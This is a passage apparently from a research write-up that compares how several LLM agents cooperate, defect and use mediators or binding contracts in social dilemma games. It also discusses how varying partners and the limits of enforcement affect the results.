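Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and earned less than if everyone had defected. With a mediator, the newer models did far better than GPT-4o, which often failed to delegate even when it understood that delegating was the best move. This is fairly direct evidence that stronger models can benefit from deals that a weaker one can't use well, although GPT-4o differs from the others in training as well as ability. Reasoning made little difference to Gemini's results with mediators or contracts.

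Agents cooperated much less reliably when their partners changed. The average score fell from 0.59 with a fixed partner to 0.32 with varying ones, and to 0.23 when agents also saw the records of their partners' partners. The models even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

Contracts also moved points from some agents to others. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. Binding deals can therefore raise the total score while leaving some agents with a much smaller share, as Zhang and colleagues found when negotiators differed in capability.

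The results for contracts and mediation depend on perfect enforcement. An agent could reject a contract but couldn't break one it had accepted, because the game moved the points automatically. The mediator always followed its published plan. The agents therefore had to recognise and accept a good deal, but they never had to convince a rival that they would keep it.

Agents in these dilemmas are also less likely to disagree over which deal to make, because each dilemma has an obvious cooperative outcome. In Chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve, so the same contracts could give both drivers a reason to commit to a demand before bargaining starts.
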